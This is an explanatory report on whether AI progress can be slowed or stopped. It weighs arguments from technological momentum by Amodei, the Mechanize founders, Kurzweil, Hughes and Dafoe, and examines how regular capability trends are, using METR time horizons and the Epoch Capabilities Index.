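# Is AI progress hard to stop? How to evaluate arguments from momentum

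## What arguments from momentum say about AI

An argument from momentum is an argument that a technology will keep advancing at roughly its present pace, whatever particular people or institutions decide. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use it mostly against proposals to stop or slow work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date and the companies that build them. If the argument is right, such proposals might change who builds the next systems but would hardly change when those systems arrive. Some people who make the argument welcome rapid progress, and others think it is dangerous.

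AI progress depends on both internal and external factors. Internal factors are part of the research itself, such as discoveries that build on earlier ones. External factors are the money, chips, electricity, staff and legal permission that research needs from outside. Much of the disagreement about momentum is over how much of the pace of progress each group explains.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the strongest recent statement of the argument in January 2026. Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of AI, he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He gives several reasons in a short passage, and each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

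One reason AI progress may be hard to stop is that the recipe is simple. Once developers combine suitable data with enough computing power, Amodei writes, powerful AI can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously". (By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies.) His evidence is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. These laws describe how AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. A simple method with predictable returns is hard to keep secret and easy to repeat. Amodei also says that the invention of the transistor probably made powerful AI inevitable. That may be so, but engineers built the first transistors around 1947, and even if powerful AI has been inevitable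 since then, it could still arrive a decade earlier or later.

Competition is another reason AI progress may be hard to stop. Amodei expects that if one company declines to build a system, others will build it nearly as fast. This argument requires only that several companies be at a similar stage of development. It counts against one company holding back, but not against all of them stopping together.

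Amodei argues that even if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop, and he attributes this to the technology's economic and military value. He estimates the economic value at trillions of dollars a year, and thinks that money explains why even modest rules have had trouble passing in the American political system.

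Of these reasons, only the simple recipe is an internal factor. The rest are predictions about what executives and governments will choose. Even the recipe requires chips, which somebody must manufacture. In his next paragraph, Amodei proposes to hold back authoritarian states "for a few years" by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies time to build more carefully. He says in a footnote that export controls on chips appear to be mostly working. His own reasons therefore support a narrower conclusion than "untenable", that restraint by one company or one group of countries achieves little while its rivals can still buy the hardware. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was calling for slower progress, although the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still described stopping or pausing as infeasible.

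### A fixed order of discovery

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a more sweeping argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. Their view is a form of technological determinism.

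Barnett and his co-authors' main evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and his co-authors quote, thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. They add that societies with no contact also developed in similar ways. The Old World and the Americas had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, and he met a state with irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army.

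The pairs of inventors are good evidence that individuals are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium just as soon. The pairs are weaker evidence about pace, because both members of each pair drew on the same earlier discoveries at the same moment. The Mexican case is evidence against a fixed pace. Cortés came in ocean-going ships and the Aztecs had none, so two societies on a similar path can be at very different stages of it at the same time.

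The essay's one example from AI also supports two conclusions. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they read the short gap as a sign that invention follows quickly once the conditions are in place. But the example also implies that the supply of chips set the earliest possible date for such a model, and that a smaller supply would have delayed it. The three founders do not really deny this. They grant that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible and hold only that nobody can forgo one that brings large and quick advantages. Their thesis is about which technologies are eventually developed, so it does not refute a proposal to slow down.

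Several replies address this gap. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a writer who accepts the label "technodeterminist" points out that a good deal of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers rather than the sea, some of it for a million years, and that societies too can hold out against incentives for a long time. The route also matters. The United States, Canada and India were all going to leave British rule, but they did so in very different ways and with very different death tolls. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first even if they cannot halt development altogether. Jan Kulveit, in a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the founders treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent, when it could improve at coordinating. These replies don't show that a slowdown of AI would succeed, but they do show that a fixed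 endpoint, if there is one, leaves the timing open.

### Kurzweil's law

The idea that technology accelerates by its own logic is much older than modern AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction and later predicted that progress would rise towards infinity by 2025. The best-known modern form is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

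Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use the tools of one generation to design the next. Any single method follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. When one method reaches its limit, he argues, another replaces it, and the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. This measure doubled every three years before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

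Kurzweil also gave a small mathematical model, which repays a closer look. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *V* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *N* total spending on computation. He assumes that power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computation people pay for:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

Substituting the first line into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*NW*. If spending is constant, knowledge grows exponentially at the rate *c*₁*c*₂*N*, so it doubles every ln 2/(*c*₁*c*₂*N*) years. If spending grows exponentially, as Kurzweil assumes, the growth rate rises too, and he gets his "double" exponential. Because the growth rate is proportional to *N*, a doubling time of one year would become two years if the world halved its spending on computation and kept it there. The pace in this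 classic statement of technological momentum therefore depends directly on money, an external factor, and Kurzweil names the competitive marketplace as the force that drives the law.

Critics have mostly disputed the shape of the growth curve. According to Fisher and Severini, the forecaster Theodore Modis holds that anything growing under competition meets natural limits, so Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Modis's own record is a reason not to trust either shape. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini find a different problem in a later version of the argument, by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. He sometimes treats exponential growth as a property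 of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, production costs and executives' incentives, all of which can change.

### The case that people set the pace

The opposite view is that the pace of AI depends on funding, supply and policy, so whoever controls those can change it. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Emerging technologies go where the money is, and regulation shifts it by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

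A defender of this position can add that every large training run is a purchase, which requires a board to approve the budget, a manufacturer to allocate the chips, a utility to connect the building and a government to allow it. Scaling laws do not weaken this point, since they relate performance to computing power and do not predict whether anyone will keep buying more of it. Capability could have risen smoothly largely because spending did, in which case it would rise more slowly if spending growth slowed. Research may also be getting harder. Fisher and Severini cite work by economists, covering fields from microchips to farming, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a field has to fund twice as much research effort every 13 years to keep progressing at the same pace.

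Both sides of the dispute therefore appeal to money. Amodei thinks the prize is so large that rules restraining AI will rarely pass, while Karpf thinks rules decide what counts as a prize. Both could be right, since it is quite possible that a cut in funding or chips would slow AI a great deal and that no government will ever impose one. An estimate of how much AI progress slows when an input falls by a given amount would show how much such a cut matters, but whether a government would impose it is a political question.

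### How companies build a frontier model

These AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the output is noise at first.

In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software measures the error of the predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently and has learned many facts. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving an equation, and an automatic test, another model or a person scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

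Before and between large training runs, researchers test changes to the network, the data or the training procedure on smaller models and keep the ones that help. These experiments use the same sort of chips as training large models and serving customers, so a company short of chips can test fewer ideas.

Compute means computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would train the model in about 17 days, and 5,000 would take about 35. Regulators like this measure because they can count the operations. *Policy on the AI Exponential*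 (Amodei, June 2026) proposes compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A company that uses four times as much compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Chips are easier to restrict than methods because they are physical goods with a price and an owner. A better method can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, which is why believers in momentum put so much weight on algorithmic progress. But researchers usually find better methods by running experiments, which require chips.

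To make the argument testable, this report first restates it as claims that evidence could contradict. It then examines how regular the trend is, what additional compute achieves, whether algorithmic gains build up on their own, and whether AI systems that do AI research make progress self-sustaining. Next, it covers the external factors that support the trend (money, chips, power and law) and whether competing developers can slow down, as some tried to do in 2026. Finally, it considers the delay a pause would cause, the record of other technologies that governments slowed or stopped, and the effect of believing that progress is inevitable.

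## Turning the argument into claims that can be tested

People who say AI progress is hard to stop may have in mind any of four mechanisms, meaning causal processes that would keep progress going when somebody tries to slow it. Amodei's passage combines several of them.

- **Internal research dynamics.** Discoveries make further discoveries easier, so researchers would keep finding better methods even with less money or fewer chips.
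- **AI that speeds up AI research.** AI systems write code and run experiments, so each generation shortens the work on the next.
- **Competition between developers.** A developer that slows down loses ground to one that doesn't, so either it keeps going or a rival takes its place.
- **Invested capital and institutions.** Once companies have built data centres and won customers, and governments have made plans that rely on them, many people would lose something if progress stopped, and they resist.

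| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it | What it would defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research dynamics | Pace barely changes when money, chips or staff fall | Pace falls roughly in proportion to the cut | Limits on chips or funding |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Pace rises as systems improve, even with fixed chips and staff | Better systems, but no faster progress with fixed chips and staff | Limits imposed late |
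| Competition between developers | When one developer slows, rivals expand and fill the gap | Rivals slow too, or fail to fill the gap | Restraint by one company or country |
| Invested capital and institutions | Resistance to limits grows with the size and age of the industry | Companies cancel projects cheaply, or lawmakers restrict a large industry easily | Limits that arrive after the industry has grown |

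Competition and invested capital explain why people keep supplying money, chips and legal permission, but not how much AI progress would slow if the supply fell. Someone can consistently believe that rivals would replace any company that withdrew and that a worldwide chip shortage would slow AI sharply. A common mistake is to defend one mechanism with evidence for another. For example, someone who claims that research has its own momentum, then learns that it depends heavily on chips, may reply that China will buy the chips anyway. That may be true, but it is a claim about Chinese policy and the chip trade, and it doesn't show that research has its own momentum.

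### Why technologies arrive in an order

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Heilbroner gave the classic argument that technology has an internal logic. He thought technologies follow a fixed sequence, in which the steam mill must come after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

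Heilbroner also explained why technologies should appear in a sequence. Engineers are limited by what people already know and by what the industry of their time can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but as a toy. A useful one required large iron cylinders cast accurately enough for a piston to fit, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled with the fit in the eighteenth century. Other industries had to change their products too, which required specialised firms and a large stock of capital. Heilbroner called the slow accumulation of that capital an independent regulator of what technology can do, so even in his account an external factor helps to set the pace.

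Heilbroner thought his evidence made a fixed sequence plausible but did not prove it, and he limited the claim to societies that want to develop such technology. He also accepted that rewards and public policy influence its direction. French and English manufacturers both tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system did not catch on in either country because governments took no interest and the market gave no incentive. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that technology looks like an automatic force mainly in periods when markets are strong and public control is still rudimentary. If he is right, momentum should be weaker wherever public control is stronger, a prediction that evidence could contradict.

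Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the training of neural networks in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said researchers worked out how to do it long before the method had much effect, because computing was too expensive. He added that the discovery could not have come very late, since any doctoral student can stumble on it once computing is cheap enough. Dafoe infers that each breakthrough has a period when it is almost bound to happen. As in the GPT-4 example, though, the cost of computing determines when that period begins.

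### Why large systems become hard to change

The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of "technological momentum" in a 1983 book on the history of electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises the book's view that social pressures and technical possibilities together decide how a technology develops, so Hughes did not mean that technology drives itself. He studied the whole system around the machines, including utilities, banks, engineering schools and regulators. Outsiders can easily influence such a system while it is young, but as it grows, it becomes harder to change and influences its surroundings more. Momentum in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on a system's age and size.

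Hughes took the metaphor from physics, where momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* describes a technology's "mass" as the firms committed to it, the money they have already spent, the infrastructure, and the rules and standards written around it. The "speed" is the pace of technical development. The comparison implies that momentum can be overcome, since a steady opposing force eventually stops any moving object. A heavier or faster object needs more force or more time.

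Hughes's own history includes a clear case of law holding a technology back. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) compared electricity supply in Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one system with several large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, and its people paid more for electricity and used little of it. The cause was a series of laws Parliament had passed from 1882, not British physics or engineering. The laws kept supply within the boundaries of local government so that local councils could regulate or buy the companies. Hughes had also studied places where nervous town councils stopped electrification for many years, and according to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, such episodes convinced him that technology is "quite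 tamable".

Dafoe uses the same history to make nearly the opposite point. He told 80,000 Hours that Britain kept its local systems while it could afford to and moved to a national grid when their cost became too high. The two readings are compatible, because political choices delayed large-scale electricity supply for decades before economic pressure eventually overcame them.

Invested capital can also work against progress. Hughes found that Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for ships, could rarely find an established manufacturer willing to give up a product line in which it had invested money and skill. He often had to create a new company to make his inventions. An AI industry with large investments in today's chips and methods might likewise resist restrictions on them and neglect a better method that needed different equipment. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting argue in *Reconfiguration,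 Contestation, and Decline* that large systems can still be reorganised, meet opposition or decline after the phase of momentum.

It is hard to tell how much momentum of this kind AI has. *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog post, says that advancing frontier AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars and that only two companies do it, a count that leaves out Google. The post adds that these companies have little political power to oppose regulation. If so, AI has a lot of money behind it but few committed firms. The claim about political power is doubtful, though, because Amodei observes that even modest rules have had trouble passing. A better test is whether restrictions become harder to pass as investment grows.

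### How competition can select technologies

"Technological determinism" is mostly a term of criticism, but in 2015 Dafoe tried to make it useful by separating the claims it covers. Some are about people who achieve political aims through design, such as the planners of Paris, whose straight boulevards helped cavalry reach riots. Others are about sunk costs, as when a city built for cars is hard to rebuild for pedestrians, or about unintended consequences. The most ambitious are about long trends, such as the steady increase in how much energy societies use and how fast people travel. Dafoe thinks military and economic competition explains many of these trends.

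First, one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war. It then gains resources at its neighbours' expense, so they must either adopt the technology or shrink. Eventually, most of the surviving groups use it, including some that would have preferred not to. Bertram had made a similar argument about whole societies in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, where he claimed that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a state survives.

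Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose rulers centralised gun-making and let the skill die out. The policy lasted roughly 200 years, until American steamships with heavy cannon arrived in 1853, and Japan then industrialised as fast as it could. The case is good evidence that competition can override a society's choice. It is also evidence that the choice can last a very long time if rivals are far away, so this kind of selection does not imply any particular pace.

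Social constructivists, who are sociologists and historians of technology, object that "technology" is an abstraction and that anyone who looks closely at an invention will find people making choices. Hughes describes their best-known example, a study of the bicycle by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the late nineteenth century, racing cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men all wanted different machines, and manufacturers built many designs for them. Nobody at the time could tell which designs would survive, and the outcome depended on how much influence each group had. Constructivists also worry that talk of inevitability lets people avoid responsibility for what they build.

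Dafoe replied in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a pattern can be real even if nobody can see its cause up close. He imagined scientists who study waves by watching wind and thrown stones. If a colleague noticed that the tide follows the Moon but could not explain how, they would be wrong to dismiss the finding for that reason. In the same way, competition can spread a technology without anyone intending it, as long as each company or state responds to its own rivals.

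This reply refutes the claim that individual choices explain everything. But the two sides mostly address different questions. The bicycle study is about which design won, while Dafoe's mechanism is about which technologies spread. Neither measures how much faster or slower a technology would develop under different conditions.

Selection is also hard to test because people act on competition before it happens. A government may adopt a weapon because it expects a rival to, but Dafoe granted that the government's ideology could explain the decision equally well. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion can hardly explain its choices about technology. Dafoe agreed that military competition has weakened but thought warnings about national security still influence governments.

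Progress may also provoke opposition that slows it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI for including only feedback loops that make the danger worse, and no public reaction that might reverse the trend. Arguments from momentum often have the same gap. Rapid progress attracts investors, but it may also frighten voters and lead to the restrictions that these arguments assume will fail.

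### Measuring momentum as an elasticity

Each of the four mechanisms implies that some change would make little difference to the pace of AI progress. To test this, we need to compare the actual pace with what it would have been under other conditions. Observing that progress continued after a restriction isn't enough, because progress might have been twice as fast without the restriction.

Economists measure this kind of dependence with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in another that caused it:

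*ε* = (% change in pace) / (% change in input)

Suppose the best AI systems gain 12 points a year on some index of capability. The supply of AI chips then halves while everything else stays the same, and the gain falls to 9 points a year. The elasticity is the 25% fall in pace divided by the 50% fall in chip supply, or 0.5. An elasticity near 0 would mean that chips hardly matter and momentum is strong, while an elasticity of 1 would mean that progress slows in proportion to the cut. Kurzweil's model predicts accelerating progress, but its elasticity with respect to spending is exactly 1.

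For changes as large as this one, the simple ratio depends on where the calculation starts. If the chip supply later doubled back to its original level, the input would rise by 100% and the pace by 33%, giving a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0.5. With logarithms, the ratio is ln(9/12) / ln(1/2), or about 0.42, in both directions. People comparing two published estimates should check that both use the same method.

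Competition affects how much a policy reduces an input such as chips. Suppose that companies with 40% of the world's AI chips stop using them for frontier research, but rivals buy enough new chips to replace three quarters of the loss. The total falls by only 10%. With a simple elasticity of 0.5, the pace of progress falls by 5%, from 12 points a year to 11.4. If the rivals had bought nothing, it would have fallen by 20%, to 9.6. The same restraint has four times the effect when rivals don't replace the chips, even though research depends on chips equally in both cases. A policy's failure is therefore evidence of internal momentum only if the policy failed because the input matters little, rather than because it barely reduced the input.

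Real estimates are much less tidy than this. Money, chips and staff have mostly grown together, so it is hard to tell which of them drove progress. Fast progress also leads investors to spend more, which can make spending seem to have a larger effect than it does. The best evidence comes from changes in one input that were unrelated to AI progress, such as those caused by an accident at a chip factory or a new export rule.

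The measurement period also matters. A company that stops buying chips still has last year's chips and a list of untested ideas, so its progress might hardly slow for a year and then slow a lot. The elasticity measured over that first year would be close to 0, and an observer could wrongly conclude that progress doesn't depend on buying chips.

### Predictable progress can be stoppable

Arguments from momentum often conflate three claims: that AI progress is predictable, that it will continue, and that nobody could stop it. Dafoe, for instance, compares scaling laws to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because both seem to let people predict progress years ahead. He is right that such regularity needs an explanation, but the explanation may lie within human control.

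Suppose a company doubles its training compute every year, and each doubling adds 5 points to its models' score on a test. The scores for the first four years are 50, 55, 60 and 65, so the obvious prediction for the fifth is 70. Then the board freezes the compute budget. If the company's methods stay the same, the next model scores 65 again. Progress had been predictable, partly because the budget grew so steadily, but a single vote by the board stopped it. The relation between compute and scores held throughout, and an observer could have used it to predict the effect of the freeze.

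The reverse also happens. Nobody can predict the date of the next large earthquake, and nobody can prevent it.

The claim that progress will continue is largely a forecast of what people will decide. Evidence for it includes chip orders, construction plans and the views of legislators. The claim that nobody could stop progress is about what would happen if people with enough power tried. Expecting no government to act is therefore not a reason to conclude that action would be useless. The forecast may even prove correct because everyone believes that action would be useless.

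A claim that something is inevitable also needs a time limit. *On Inevitability* suggests saying "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years, because almost anything might happen eventually. Artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be nearly certain within a thousand years and still be avoidable for the next ten. The evidence for the longer period, such as the order in which technologies appear, is little help in judging the shorter one.

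### Stopping, delaying and changing direction

Stopping a technology permanently requires every capable group to refrain, including groups that don't exist yet. Simultaneous discovery and selection by competition are strong evidence that this is unlikely. If many people can find a method and it makes its users stronger, somebody will probably use it eventually.

Delaying progress requires much less than stopping it. If progress ran at half its usual pace for four years, then returned to normal without developers catching up, the frontier would be two years behind where it would otherwise have been. Someone who argues from momentum that delay is impossible would need evidence that the elasticities are close to 0, or that no policy can reduce the inputs.

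Changing the direction of AI progress means changing what researchers develop first, or for what purpose, and it need not slow the total pace. One version is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car. He thinks the idea is important but is unsure how often it can work. Someone must find two technically possible paths before the market has settled on one, then predict where each will lead, and he considers both steps very hard. An elasticity for AI as a whole cannot show whether policy can change direction, since a policy might leave total progress unchanged while moving a large share of it from one kind of research to another.

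## Checking how regular the trend is

People who argue from momentum usually start with a chart showing AI improving along a smooth curve for years, and then extend the curve. A reader can test how regular the trend is by choosing a measure of capability and a starting date, fitting the trend using only the data up to some past date, and checking how far later results fall from the forecast. A close fit to data that was already available is weaker evidence, because anyone who tries enough measures and starting dates will find a combination that gives a smooth curve.

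### METR's time horizons

The best-known curve plots the time horizons of AI models and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear success criteria that software can check. METR pays experienced contractors to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed.

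Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Success also falls slowly beyond the 50% point, so the model would still complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks.

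### How the starting date changes the rate

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR fitted trends from three starting dates. If a horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) a year. The last column extends each trend from Opus 4.5's horizon.

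| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast nine months after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 23 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 45 hours |

After only nine months, the fastest trend gives a horizon three times as long as the slowest. An early starting date provides a longer record and leaves less room for picking a date that gives a convenient result. A later date is better if the growth rate has changed, and it probably has. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the 196.5 days estimated from the full record. The rate since 2024 rests on fewer models, and METR gave no interval for it. Nobody can consistently claim both that the trend has been steady since 2019 and that horizons grow 17-fold a year.

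METR published a new set of measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, which is between the rates since 2023 and since 2024.

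OpenAI released Astra about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so the table's last column serves as a forecast for Astra. A working week of 40 hours is close to the fastest forecast and nearly three times the slowest. The comparison is rough because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in between, but it suggests that people who relied on the full record since 2019 expected too little progress.

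### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

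The shallow curve makes this worse. In the example above, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 40% of 24-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon completes 50%. On 31 tasks of about that length, the second model would complete about three more.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how sensitive the figures are to which tasks are included and how they are scored. The model's 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. Without the failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In March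 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its method that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

Errors of this size matter less when the trend is so steep. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress, and a 40% cut about three months. Errors that grow with the horizon are more serious because they change the slope. METR found that most reasonable alternatives to its method lower the 50% horizons of recent models and affect older ones less, so the true trend may be somewhat slower than the published one.

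### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, assuming that scores rise along an S-curve as capability passes difficulty. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The method resembles METR's, except that Epoch infers difficulty from models' scores instead of from how long tasks take people.

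The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126, OpenAI's December 2024 reasoning model o1 about 142, and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch found that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, reaching about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then. It also found that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning.

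The two measures agree well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or eightfold growth. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, since both rely mostly on tasks whose answers software can check.

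Arguments about whether AI progress is "exponential" are less informative than they sound. For the same models, the ECI rises roughly in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do. A higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. Lewis is right that the shape of the curve depends on the units, but forecasts can still be tested if the forecaster chooses the measure in advance and keeps to it.

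Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it has not released. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's progress had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress since October 2025 has been an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can hardly check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually low.

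The choice of models also matters. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as one jump with no lasting acceleration, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

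AI progress sped up in 2024 and may have sped up again in late 2025, so the trend is not a single smooth curve. Neither speed-up supports the claim that progress continues at its own pace whatever developers do. The first roughly coincided with a change in how developers trained models, and a different change could slow progress.

### Tasks that software cannot score

METR's November update also tested models on work that requires judgment. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where software can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may be unusually fast.

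Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times contractors who come to each task without context, and an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster, so a task METR counts as an hour would take an employee less time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted, and this difference in measurement would not explain the slower growth. That finding covers only four months, and his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

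Epoch's staff gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest ECI scores of any model. So a steady trend in benchmark scores is weak evidence of an equally steady trend in useful work.

### How wrong an extrapolation is likely to be

Even a well-measured trend gives an uncertain forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how uncertain such forecasts are in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the costs of 53 technologies from memory chips to Japanese beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

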